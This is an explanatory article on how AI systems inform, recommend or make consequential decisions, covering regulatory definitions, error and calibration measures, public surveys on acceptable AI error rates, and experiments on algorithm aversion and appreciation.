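# The perceived limits of AI systems and whether they should make important decisions

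## What it means for an AI system to make a decision

An AI system is software that produces predictions, recommendations, decisions or text. Banks use AI systems to assess loan applications, hospitals to sort patients by urgency, employers to screen résumés and government departments to process benefit claims. Sometimes the software only gives information to an official, and sometimes it decides a case before anyone has looked at it. People describe both as "letting AI decide", which makes it hard to tell what a critic of the practice objects to.

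Not every automatic output is a decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, describes a decision in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) as a conclusion that follows some evaluation and that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. A business that accepts only certain payment cards made its decision when it chose the cards, and the terminal that rejects a card just applies the rule. But a lettings platform's software makes a judgement about someone when it weighs their rental history, landlords' ratings and payment behaviour and then blocks the lease. Canadian federal rules make nearly the same distinction. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, software that enforces a legal minimum age of 18 falls outside the rules because applying the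 limit requires no judgement.

### Four roles

When someone applies for a loan, an AI system that informs gathers the applicant's income, debts and repayment history, may add a written summary, and leaves the decision to a loan officer. A system that recommends also gives a risk score or a proposed answer, such as "refuse", which the officer may accept or reject. A system that decides subject to human review issues the refusal itself, and the refusal stands unless a person changes it. A system that decides alone issues the refusal without anyone having considered the case, which lawyers call a solely automated decision.

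The Government of Canada applies its rules to all four roles, including preparing a summary for an officer to read. A summary that leaves out a repaid debt can lead to a rejected application, just as a bad score can.

In practice, the hardest distinction to draw is between recommending and deciding. An officer who approves every recommendation without opening the file is a decision-maker in name only. The United States Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets policy for federal hiring, looks at what the official does. Under its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, an AI output generally does not count as the "principal basis" for a decision if an official has independently reviewed the supporting data and evaluated the reasoning before adopting it. The ICO sets a stricter test, under which the reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome, training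 in the system's limits and a grasp of the relevant facts, and must apply all this to each case, so spot checks do not suffice. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also reports that organisations implement such involvement inconsistently, so a reviewer's formal role may differ from what they do in practice.

"Human review" can mean that an officer checks each refusal before the letter goes out, or that an officer looks only when a customer complains. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software decides in real time whether to offer a higher credit limit, with no person involved unless the customer challenges the result. The regulator classes this as a decision without meaningful human involvement, because a person has to be able to intervene before the decision reaches the customer, though many people would say the decision is subject to review. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes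 an even looser arrangement that researchers have begun to study, AI deciding under human supervision, in which people watch the system and step in only when it reports an anomaly. How many errors reviewers catch under any of these arrangements has to be measured and cannot be inferred from the term "human review".

An AI system can do work without deciding what to do with the result. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a survey of software developers, separates who acts from who decides. Most of the developers would accept work that AI had produced while keeping the decisions for themselves, but for design and human-facing work the typical respondent would accept only suggestions. A system can also have several roles within a single process. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) illustrates this with a ten-step scale of automation, on which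 one system may carry out an action entirely by itself and then only suggest how to interpret the result. A lender's software might likewise reject some applications outright, recommend an interest rate for others and only summarise the file for the rest.

### Importance and complexity

Objections to AI decisions often refer to a decision's importance, which depends on how severe its effects are, whether anyone can undo them and how many people they reach. A refused car loan is a setback that another lender may put right the next week, but a patient who does not get an intensive-care bed may die.

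Canadian departments have to estimate importance with a questionnaire, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which sorts each automated system into one of four levels. It covers effects on rights, health and economic interests, and how long those effects last and whether they can be reversed. In its 2023 version, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* described the typical effects at the lowest level as "reversible and brief" and at the highest as "irreversible and perpetual". The score also depends on factors other than importance. Questions about impact carry at most 52 of the 169 available points, fewer than the 55 for questions about the data, so a modest decision that uses sensitive records can score higher than its consequences alone would justify.

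Automation can increase the number of people a mistake affects. If a loan officer misreads one type of payslip, she harms the applicants she sees, but the same mistake in a bank's software harms every applicant with that payslip, at every branch, until someone notices. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) lists this among the main risks of automated decisions, noting that even a mundane error such as out-of-date data can quickly affect large numbers of people.

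The complexity of a decision is how hard it is to make well. A decision may depend on many interacting factors. People may also disagree about its goals. For example, doctors who agree on every fact about two patients can still disagree about whether the last bed should go to the sicker one or the one more likely to recover, and more data will not resolve that. A decision can also be hard because the people making it may learn late, or never, whether they were right.

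In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to reconcile favourable and sceptical research on expert intuition. They concluded that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the setting is and whether the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. The person's confidence is a poor guide to that quality. Fire commanders meet both conditions. They usually draw a single plan from more than a decade of experience, imagine carrying it out, then act on it and soon see whether the fire spreads. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that expertise requires immediate and accurate feedback on a predictable task. Many officials work without such feedback. *Expertise*, a chapter on decision-making in companies, points out that recruiters rarely see how their choices perform and judges get no rapid feedback on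 parole. A lender may wait years for a default, and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Software that learns from past cases has the same problem, because it has only the same recorded outcomes to learn from.

The importance of a decision is separate from its complexity. Checking whether a claimant has reached the legal age for a benefit takes one date and no judgement, yet a wrong answer can leave someone unable to pay the rent. A video service that recommends films may weigh thousands of past viewings against tastes that its customers could not put into words, but the ICO does not normally regard the result as a significant decision. High stakes alone are therefore no evidence that software will do a task badly, nor does difficulty alone show that mistakes would do much harm. Parole decisions are both important and complex, which is partly why they dominate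 the debate.

### Three kinds of system

The evidence on AI decisions covers three different kinds of software. The oldest is the scoring formula, which combines a limited set of inputs using fixed weights. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) mentions one that uses demographic, clinical and laboratory measurements to estimate a patient's risk of needing a permanent stoma after colon cancer surgery. A trained classifier finds its own patterns in many past examples. One such model predicts atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from electrocardiograms that show a normal rhythm. A large language model (LLM) has learned from large amounts of text, and it answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It may not have been trained specifically for the decision it is asked to make.

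Findings about one kind of system do not automatically hold for another. Kahneman and Klein recount how the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients, 861 in all, were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula that imitated each clinician and tried both on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They used no information that the clinicians lacked, but they were more consistent. A formula always gives the same result for the same file, while people often reach different conclusions about it on different days. An LLM can also answer the same question differently, depending on the wording or the occasion, so Goldberg's result is no reason to trust one.

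A trained classifier may do well on patients like those it learned from and worse on others, which is why Van Calster and colleagues stress testing on people from a different place or period. Errors can be harder to define for an LLM than for a classifier, which is either right or wrong when it predicts "ill". An LLM's advice may name the right disease but the wrong dose, so researchers have to decide how to mark it before they can count errors. Developers also replace LLMs often, so a published error rate may describe a model that few people still use.

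### Counting errors

Suppose a hospital tests a system on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have a certain disease. The system flags 18 of the 20. It also flags 49 of the 980 healthy patients.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Healthy | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The 49 healthy patients the system flagged are false positives, and the 2 ill patients it missed are false negatives. The base rate, the share of all patients who have the disease, is 2%. The system is right about 18 ill and 931 healthy patients, which gives it an accuracy of 94.9%. A rule that flags nobody is right about all 980 healthy patients and has an accuracy of 98%, though it never finds anyone who is ill. Van Calster and colleagues note that the rarer a condition is, the more easily such a rule beats a real model on accuracy.

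In the same table, the system catches 90% of the ill patients, a proportion statisticians call sensitivity, but only 18 of the 67 patients it flags, or about 27%, are ill. A patient who has just been flagged wants to know the second figure. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all patients who have the disease. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had the disease and the system performed exactly as before, it would flag 180 ill and 40 healthy patients, and about 82% of its flags would be correct. A hospital that buys the system for general screening because of a good result from a specialist clinic, where the disease is common, may find that far more of the flags are wrong than the clinic's result suggested.

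Many systems give a probability instead of a flag, so they also need good calibration, which means that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If the system gave each of its 67 flagged patients a 27% chance of being ill, it would be well calibrated for that group. If it gave each of them a 90% chance, it would flag the same people but badly mislead their doctors. Van Calster and colleagues found miscalibration in ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, when they examined it on 894 women awaiting surgery. Given one woman with a malignant tumour and one with a benign tumour, ADNEX assigned the higher probability to the woman with the malignant tumour 91% of the time. But its probabilities were too low overall, and 23% more of the tumours proved malignant than it had predicted.

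Whether a system's errors are acceptable depends on how much harm each kind does. The usual threshold for advanced surgery with ADNEX is a 10% probability of cancer, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one that a patient needs. When developers of such thresholds consulted clinicians from several countries, the answers ranged from 5% to 40%, so the clinicians disagreed about how many unnecessary operations were acceptable.

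The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 patients. Compared with flagging nobody, the system finds 18 ill people but raises 49 false alarms, or about 2.7 for each person found. Flagging everybody would find the last two ill people but add 931 false alarms, or about 465 for each. The system is therefore the best of the three options if finding one ill person matters more than about 2.7 false alarms but less than about 465. Flagging nobody still scores higher on accuracy because missed patients and false alarms count equally against accuracy.

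The harm from an error also depends on the system's role. If the system only informs a doctor, a false positive may lead to a second blood test. If the system decides alone, the same error may lead to treatment for a disease the patient does not have. A single accuracy figure therefore cannot show whether a system is fit to decide. Even good discrimination and calibration are not enough, according to Van Calster and colleagues, because neither measures the harm from errors.

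### Belief, measurement and permission

Disputes about AI decisions mix three questions that need different evidence. The first is what people believe about AI systems and would accept from them. Surveys can answer this, and they generally find the public reluctant to let AI decide alone. The second is how often the systems err and what happens when they do. Answering it requires testing them on real cases and, ideally, giving the same tests to the people who make the decisions now. The third is what AI systems should be allowed to decide, which depends on values and law as well as facts.

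Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Applicants may distrust a bank's software for reasons unrelated to its record, so their distrust is not evidence of how well the software predicts default. Even an excellent record would not show that the bank may refuse someone without a hearing. One developer in *You Shall Not Pass!* was happy for AI to take over code review if it proved capable, but still wanted a mandatory human check afterwards. These views are consistent because capability and the human check were separate conditions for handing over the work.

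## Which decisions people would give to AI, and how many errors they accept

Several polls in 2026 asked Americans what they would let AI do. The most direct evidence about decisions comes from the National AI Opinion Monitor, a survey project led by Rutgers University researchers, which asked about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten adults would let AI make the final call on these without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% would keep AI out of the decision. More people would let AI assist without making the final call than would let it decide unsupervised, with 34% choosing this for hiring and 26% for parole. None of these answers quite describes a system that decides subject to human review.

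The company PureSpectrum ran the survey online between 5 July and 1 August 2026, with 5,154 respondents. It used a nonprobability sample, filling quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region instead of drawing people at random. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the population. Weighting can correct for a shortage of older or rural respondents, but not for an unusual attitude to technology among people who answer online surveys. Such a bias might move the figures by several points, but it could hardly reduce a majority in favour of AI decisions to a share below 10%. Rutgers found a similar result when it surveyed 1,728 New Jersey residents in the summer of 2025. Only 7% to 9% would let AI make the final decision in the same five areas, according to ROI-NJ's *Rutgers researchers find broad adoption of AI in N.J* (2025).

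People who refuse to let AI decide on parole may think it would decide badly, or may object even if it decided well. A question in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) helps to separate these reasons. Interviewers asked people to suppose it were proven that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human, and then asked whether they would rather rely solely on the AI, solely on a human or on both. Only 3% chose the AI alone, 14% the human alone and 81% both. The pollsters reached 1,397 adults by dialling random telephone numbers between 19 and 23 March 2026, so the sample represents the population better than an online panel would.

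By their own account, most Americans would therefore not rely on AI alone even if it were proven more accurate. Their answers do not show that they care about something other than accuracy. A patient may choose the combination because she expects two readers to catch more than one would, and the question did not specify how accurate the combination would be. People are also reluctant to let AI make lower-stakes decisions. In the same poll, 80% said they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules.

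Americans' opinion of AI's abilities has improved slightly on some tasks. Gallup and Bentley University asked them in 2023 and again in 2026 whether AI does various tasks better than people, about as well or worse. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share answering "worse" fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of that change went to "about as well" rather than "better". Opinion on hiring recommendations hardly changed. Americans still tended to rate AI below people on every task included in both surveys. The share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026.

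Answers to general questions about trust may have little to do with how well AI works. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans told Rutgers they were confident AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the share had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. Members of both parties had much the same products available, so the products' performance can't easily explain this reversal. Respondents also knew less about AI than they thought. Asked whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, they answered correctly 48% of the time on average. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics, compared with 59% of all adults, but they judged only 49% of the statements correctly.

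### Stated trust and actual use

Most people would not give AI the final decision, but many now ask it for advice. About half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, and 20% have used one for medical advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew surveyed 5,119 members of its panel between 17 and 23 February. Quinnipiac University also found that 20% had used AI for medical advice, but only 21% of its respondents thought they could trust information from AI most or almost all of the time.

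People can use AI without trusting it if they check its answers, but many don't check. In a poll of 1,501 U.S. adults by the research company Morning Consult and the Washington AI Network, an industry and policy forum, about one in four had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it elsewhere. Among those who use AI several times a day, the figure was 58%, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Yet only 16% of all respondents trusted AI "a lot" to be accurate. A person who follows advice without checking it has in effect let the system decide, even if they tell pollsters that people should make the final decisions.

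The finding that many people act on unchecked answers is credible, but the exact figure of 58% is uncertain. Heavy users made up 18% of the sample, or roughly 270 people, so the figure could easily be off by six points. Heavy users also have more chances in a week to act on an unchecked answer than someone who asks a single question, and the published finding does not separate recipes from doses of medicine. Heavier use may even go with more checking, since 34% of daily users said they always check, compared with 15% of all adults. The poll's overall level of use also looks high. It found that 28% had asked a chatbot about a symptom or medication in the past week, more than the 20% in the Pew and Quinnipiac surveys who had ever used AI for medical advice. Different wording may explain part of the gap, and an online sample may contain too many keen users. The network released the poll on the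 day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft, and it offers the full results only to accredited journalists.

People also have good reason to accept AI advice but reject AI decisions, because they can choose how much to rely on advice. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule can ignore the answer, ask an accountant or drop the matter, but a loan applicant cannot set aside a refusal by a lender's software.

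People demand less accuracy from AI in their personal lives than at work, according to a September 2024 survey of online volunteers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia (Besanson and Todeschini, 2026, *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life*). Of the 170 who answered both questions, 67% called accurate output very or extremely important at work, and 33% said the same about their personal lives. The survey didn't define "accurate", so it shows that people set a higher standard at work but not how high that standard is. Four English-speaking countries are also a narrow basis for claims about people in general.

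### How many mistakes are too many

A few researchers have asked people for numbers. For *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (2021), Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner questioned 3,086 people in Germany through a long-running household survey that selects participants at random and interviews them in person. Some questions concerned the Schufa, the agency that rates the creditworthiness of almost everyone in the country. Interviewers asked respondents to imagine 100 insolvent people and say how many the Schufa would mistakenly rate as solvent, and then how many such mistakes they would accept at most. They repeated both questions for solvent people wrongly rated as insolvent. Other scenarios dealt with choosing suitable job applicants, predicting whether offenders would reoffend, and judging for an insurer whether a customer lived healthily.

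Respondents expected about 20 to 30 mistakes in every 100 but were willing to accept only 5 to 7. The gap appeared in all four areas, ranging from 14 percentage points for both kinds of error in credit to 21 points for reoffenders whom a program wrongly cleared.

Respondents expected too much accuracy in one of the two cases the researchers could check. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to assess offenders, rates a person who goes on to reoffend as a higher risk than one who does not about 68% of the time. If it misjudged reoffenders and non-reoffenders equally often, as the researchers assumed for the comparison, that figure would correspond to about 32 mistakes per 100 people in each group. Respondents' estimates implied about 25, and 61% of respondents thought the program more accurate than it is. For credit scoring, the average guess was almost exactly right, but the benchmark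 was a figure that the Schufa published about itself.

Even the strict limits that people gave for credit would allow many wrong refusals. Only about 21 in 1,000 consumers default within a year. At the average limits in the survey, a system would have to catch 20 of those 21 and could wrongly flag 58 of the 979 who pay, so it could be wrong about nearly three in four of the 78 people it flagged. The interviewers asked about 100 insolvent and 100 solvent people, which gave respondents no reason to think about how rare default is. Someone who accepts a 6% error rate may not accept that most of the people a lender turns away would have repaid.

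The design also let respondents name a low number without having to weigh the consequences, because nobody told them that a system that misses fewer defaulters will usually refuse more reliable customers, or who would decide if the system failed their test. Interviewers always asked for the expected number first, which may have influenced the number respondents called acceptable. The answers are therefore better evidence of what people want than of what they would refuse if the alternative were worse.

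For every scenario except credit, the researchers randomly assigned half of the respondents to questions about computer programs and half to questions about human experts such as personnel managers. The two groups did not differ consistently in the errors they expected or accepted. When the task was selecting job applicants, however, people accepted somewhat fewer mistakes from software than from a manager, even though they expected software to overlook about five fewer suitable candidates per 100. Respondents over 29 accepted one or two more errors per 100 from people than from programs, while younger respondents accepted about four more from programs. These results suggest that Germans are strict about errors in general and only slightly stricter about errors by machines.

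### Medical staff and patients

A much smaller poll is often cited for the view that people forgive each other more readily than they forgive software. Radiology staff at a Copenhagen hospital had just started using a program that looks for arthritis in knee X-rays, and it misclassified its first patient. The team was surprised by its own scepticism, and at a morning conference in February 2022 it asked colleagues how often staff, and then how often AI, could acceptably make mistakes in this task. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports average acceptable error rates of 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

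The staff would accept about as many errors from human readers as earlier research had found on a similar task (10% to 14%), but only about half the 13% error rate the software had shown in testing. These averages are based on only 44 answers, given through a phone app by secretaries and administrators as well as radiologists. The researchers excluded one other person, who would have accepted errors in 30% of cases from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise the averages to about 11.7% for humans and 8.4% for AI, narrowing the gap by more than a quarter. Everyone answered both questions in the same order, so they may have used their figure for humans as a reference point for AI. The poll covers one department shortly after a disappointment, so it cannot establish a general rate of acceptable error.

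Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, used a sounder method. In spring 2025 they mailed a questionnaire to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults in Sweden. For each scenario, they told respondents how well humans currently perform and asked how many cases an AI system could acceptably miss or refer needlessly. In one scenario, a nurse decides which patients with chest pain need to be referred.

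| | Emergencies correctly referred, out of 100 | Other patients needlessly referred, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse at present | 84 | 66 |
| AI, minimum for physicians | 95 | 50 |
| AI, minimum for the public | 100 | 50 |

Both groups also wanted AI to beat the human figures for sore throats and for detecting heart attacks on an electrocardiogram. The public's demand that no emergency go unnoticed would be easy to meet on its own, since a system can avoid missing any serious disease by calling everyone sick, as Arvidsson notes in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*. The limit of 50 needless referrals makes the public's standard so hard to meet, because the system would have to catch every emergency and still make far fewer needless referrals than the nurse.

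Respondents saw how well the nurse performs, so an inflated idea of human performance cannot alone explain the high standard they set. But the researchers did not ask what they would accept from a nurse. Someone who has just read that nurses miss 16 emergencies in 100 might want nurses to do better too, so the answers show that respondents want improvement, but not necessarily that they hold machines to a stricter standard. Only 45% of the physicians (about 225) and 31% of the members of the public (about 155) replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to respond.

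Some specialists think AI should match the best of their profession. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a survey of Australian dermatologists, 30.3% said that a system supporting diagnosis should have an error rate as low as the best-performing dermatologist's. That standard is higher than the care most patients receive, since few of them see that dermatologist.

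Views look different when people have to trade one advantage for another. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease*, asked subscribers to a British eye charity's newsletter to rank 13 ways of reading retinal scans. The options varied in error rate (5%, 10% or 20%), waiting time, whether a human or AI read the scan first, and whether a human, AI or nobody checked the reading. Based on the rankings, the error rate accounted for 34% of the preference, whether the reading was checked for another 34%, and whether the first reader was a human or AI for 11%. Patients valued a second reading by AI almost as much as one by a person.

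This method makes it harder to state a preference without considering its drawbacks, because anyone who insists on a human reader may have to accept more errors or a longer wait. However, only 181 of the 374 people who began the survey finished it, and they had volunteered. Their written comments also fit the rankings poorly, since the most frequent one was that AI should assist while a human makes the final decision. People may state a principle when they write freely but give it up when keeping it would mean more errors or a longer wait. Some may also have found it too hard to express what they meant through the ranking, as seven of them said.

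Interviews can reveal reasons that rankings miss. In *Women’s perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 women at a Stockholm hospital where AI already helped read breast scans. The women expected more of AI than of a radiologist and wanted a radiologist to stay involved, though many would accept AI if it found more cancers. They also preferred the worry of extra recalls for false alarms to the risk of a missed tumour. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, but they help explain the demand for very few missed cases.

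### How safe a self-driving car must be

Self-driving cars let researchers ask people about risk in familiar terms. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 participants in total, asking Americans how much safer than the average driver a car would have to be before they rode in it. They asked a random half about a self-driving car and the other half about a human driver for a ride-hailing company, so any difference between the halves reflects who is driving.

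The first study defined safety as the share of accidents avoided, and only 11% of participants would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of them. The typical participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. If that were true, they would have 34 accidents for every 100 that an average driver has. A car that was 50% safer than average would have 50, making it more dangerous than their own driving. People who rated their own driving highly did demand safer cars. Much of the strictness is therefore a reasonable response to a mistaken belief, since most drivers cannot be that much better than average.

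In the third study, participants wanted a human driver to be safer than 68% of American drivers and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. Telling some participants that most people overrate their own abilities lowered their ratings of themselves and the safety they required of a human driver, but not the safety they required of a self-driving car. Overconfidence is evidently not the only reason people demand more of the car, and experiments on how people react when they see a machine make a mistake suggest others.

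The random assignment makes this better evidence of a double standard than the Swedish survey or the Copenhagen poll. But the choices were hypothetical, as Shariff and colleagues acknowledge, so they cannot show how people would behave when offered a ride in a real car. Shariff and colleagues also mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who relaxed soon after getting in. People might also answer differently if they learned measured crash rates instead of imagining a percentage.

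### Is a stricter standard unjustified?

Suppose software could do the Swedish nurse's job and make fewer mistakes of both kinds. The case for calling a stricter standard an unjustified double standard then runs as follows:

1. Hospitals let nurses decide which patients with chest pain to refer, although nurses miss some emergencies.
2. The software misses fewer emergencies and makes fewer needless referrals.
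3. What matters to patients is how often mistakes happen and how much harm they do.
4. No other difference between the nurse and the software justifies asking more of the software.

If all of this is true, a hospital that lets the nurse decide has no good reason to forbid the software.

One objection is that people can tolerate an error rate without approving of it. Patients may accept 16 missed emergencies in 100 because somebody has to decide and nobody better is available. The German and American studies support this reading, since people set demanding limits for experts and drivers too. But the objection is a weak argument for a ban. Even if catching 84 emergencies in 100 is not good enough, catching 90 is better, and for now patients must be assessed by either the nurse or the software.

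It is hard to prove that the software makes fewer mistakes than people do. Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate that proving self-driving cars safer than people could take billions of miles of driving, and the smaller the advantage, the more driving it takes. An early figure could easily be wrong, so a regulator may reasonably ask that the cars appear safer by some margin. The average may also not apply to a particular driver. A driver who really has half as many accidents as average would have 80% more if she switched to a car that is only 10% safer than average. She is right to refuse it, but her reason doesn't justify the authorities keeping it from everyone else.

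Counting mistakes may also leave out differences between them that matter to patients. Lenskjold and colleagues ask whether people would tolerate AI that errs as often as humans but makes different mistakes. If software missed fewer emergencies in total but nearly all of those it missed were in young women, those women would be worse off than before. This complaint is fair on the argument's own terms because it concerns harm. Error rates should therefore be measured separately for different groups of patients, for nurses as well as for software.

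Most of the dispute concerns the last premise, that nothing else distinguishes the two. Critics point out that software can repeat a mistake on a large scale. The danger is a rare fault that testing did not reveal. Repetition alone does not raise the average error rate, since many loan officers making separate mistakes may harm just as many people. For example, suppose officers wrongly refuse 5% of good applicants and software normally refuses 4%, but in one year out of 20 a fault raises the software's rate to 40%. If nobody notices all year, the software's long-run average is 5.8%, worse than the officers'. If the bank finds and repairs the fault within a month, the average is about 4.2%, better than the officers'. Scale is therefore a strong reason to monitor software and introduce it gradually. It is a weaker reason to demand a near-perfect record beforehand, because a good record in testing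 would not have revealed the fault.

Another reply concerns accountability. When a nurse wrongly sends a patient home, the patient can complain about her, and the hospital can retrain or dismiss her. When software makes the same mistake, the hospital and the manufacturer may blame each other. If nobody can fairly be held responsible, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap. A patient harmed by the software is then worse off than one with the same injury from a nurse's mistake, who can get an explanation and compensation. This difference justifies withholding a system until someone has agreed to answer for it, but it does not justify demanding a lower error rate. Halving the number of errors would still leave the remaining victims with nobody to turn to, whereas a hospital that accepts liability in advance removes the difference.

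Machines may also be easier to improve than people. A developer who corrects a fault can correct it in every copy, whereas a hospital cannot stop its nurses from ever getting tired. This argument holds that a mistake the developer could have removed is less excusable than one that comes from human limits, and that a high standard gives the developer a reason to remove it. The argument is right about incentives, but it depends on someone actually making the improvements. Lenskjold and colleagues note that medical AI approved in the United States is usually locked, so it treats the same X-ray the same way on day 100 as on day one. If a system improves mainly through use, a high standard that keeps it out of use also delays its improvement. A rule that allows a system once it is somewhat better than people, then raises the requirement every year, would preserve the incentive without the delay.

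These replies support a safety margin, continuing checks and a party who has agreed to answer for harm, but not the Swedish public's demand that software miss no emergencies where a nurse misses 16. That demand is reasonable as a hope for medicine in general, but making it a condition for replacing the nurse would preserve her errors as well as prevent the software's. The argument against a double standard is therefore sound for decisions in which only errors and their consequences matter. It does not answer someone who believes that a prisoner has a right to put his case for parole to a human being, because that objection does not depend on the error rate.

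### What it costs to wait

Among 1,000 patients with chest pain, 100 of whom have an emergency, the nurse in the Swedish example would find 84 of the emergencies and needlessly refer 594 of the other 900 patients. A system that found 90 emergencies and needlessly referred 540 patients would be better on both counts. Both the physicians and the public in the survey would still reject it, because it would find fewer than 95 emergencies and needlessly refer more than half of the other patients. A hospital that followed their wishes and kept the nurse would miss six more emergencies and make 54 more unnecessary referrals for every 1,000 patients. That is a worse result no matter how many false alarms people would accept to find one more emergency.

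The choice is less clear if the system finds 90 emergencies but needlessly refers 630 patients. Each additional emergency found then comes with six additional false alarms. The Stockholm women who preferred extra recalls would probably accept that, while staff in a crowded emergency department might not.

For traffic, the possible losses are much larger. Shariff and colleagues cite a 2017 projection by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, that compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. In the projection, allowing them earlier saves hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years, partly because cars on the road collect the data needed to improve them. This result comes from a model and depends on people using the cars. Only 11% of people said they would ride in a car that is 10% safer. If only they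 did so, and they were average drivers who drove as much as everyone else, accidents would fall by only about 1%. Allowing the cars would therefore save few lives at first, and larger gains would depend on the cars improving and more people becoming willing to ride in them.

Shariff and colleagues also warn that accidents during a premature introduction might make people reluctant to use self-driving cars, and that this reluctance might be hard to overcome later. They point out that one fatal crash involving a self-driving Uber in 2018 received far more attention than any of the roughly 37,000 other deaths on American roads that year. If such a crash set adoption back by several years, a short delay to find the worst faults might save more lives than an immediate start. But anyone who argues for a delay has to weigh the expected backlash against the people who will die in ordinary accidents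 in the meantime.

Where staff are scarce, even a system that is no better than people may be worth using. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* observes that a modestly accurate system can still help by easing workloads and widening access to care. The Copenhagen radiologists' knee program took over a common, low-risk task and left them more time for complicated scans, and they asked whether this might make software that does slightly worse than a radiologist acceptable. A patient who would otherwise wait months for a reading has to weigh the software's errors mainly against the harm of waiting, because no radiologist is available sooner.

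## Why people reject or follow advice from machines

Surveys record what people say they would accept from AI, but not what they do after receiving its advice or seeing it make a mistake. Psychologists have studied this behaviour in experiments, mostly with simple statistical models. Some found algorithm aversion, which means preferring human judgement to an algorithm that performs at least as well. Others found algorithm appreciation, which means giving advice more weight when told it comes from an algorithm. These findings may not conflict, because the participants were in different situations.

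### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to act as business school admissions officers. Participants saw real applicants' test scores, work experience and other details, and had to predict how successful each had been compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

The researchers randomly split the participants into four groups. One group made 15 predictions and learned after each how the student had done. Another saw the model's predictions and the true results. A third group made predictions and also saw the model's, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then predicted the success of ten more applicants, with a dollar paid for each prediction that came close enough. Before starting, they chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine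 their pay for all ten.

The model's forecasts missed the true result by 22 percentiles on average and the participants' by 27, so betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 instead of $1.38. Yet people who had seen both the model's results and their own were much less likely to bet on the model than people who had not seen its results. The published test statistics imply a difference of roughly 40 percentage points. Seeing their own larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on themselves.

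The drop was smaller, about 15 points, when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, a task where the model had a greater advantage and its average error was about half of theirs. When other participants chose between the admissions model and a stranger's predictions, the drop was about 24 points, so pride in one's own judgement cannot fully explain the effect. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both forecasters perform saw the model do better.

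Some loss of confidence in the model was justified. In the larger of two airline experiments, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. Human participants got only about two, so it was a mistake to abandon the model for human forecasts.

### When people prefer an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, studied people who had no track record by which to judge the advice they received. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph and could revise their guess after seeing an estimate of 163 pounds, which was the average guess of earlier participants. The researchers told some people that this estimate came from other participants and the rest that an algorithm had calculated it.

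Logg and colleagues measured how far people moved their estimates towards advice. If someone guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and changes their guess to 153, they have moved halfway, which gives the advice a weight of 50%. On average, participants gave the advice a weight of 45% if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from people. The pattern was similar when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (37% against 21%) and how much one stranger would like another as a date (38% against 26%). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the dating result, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

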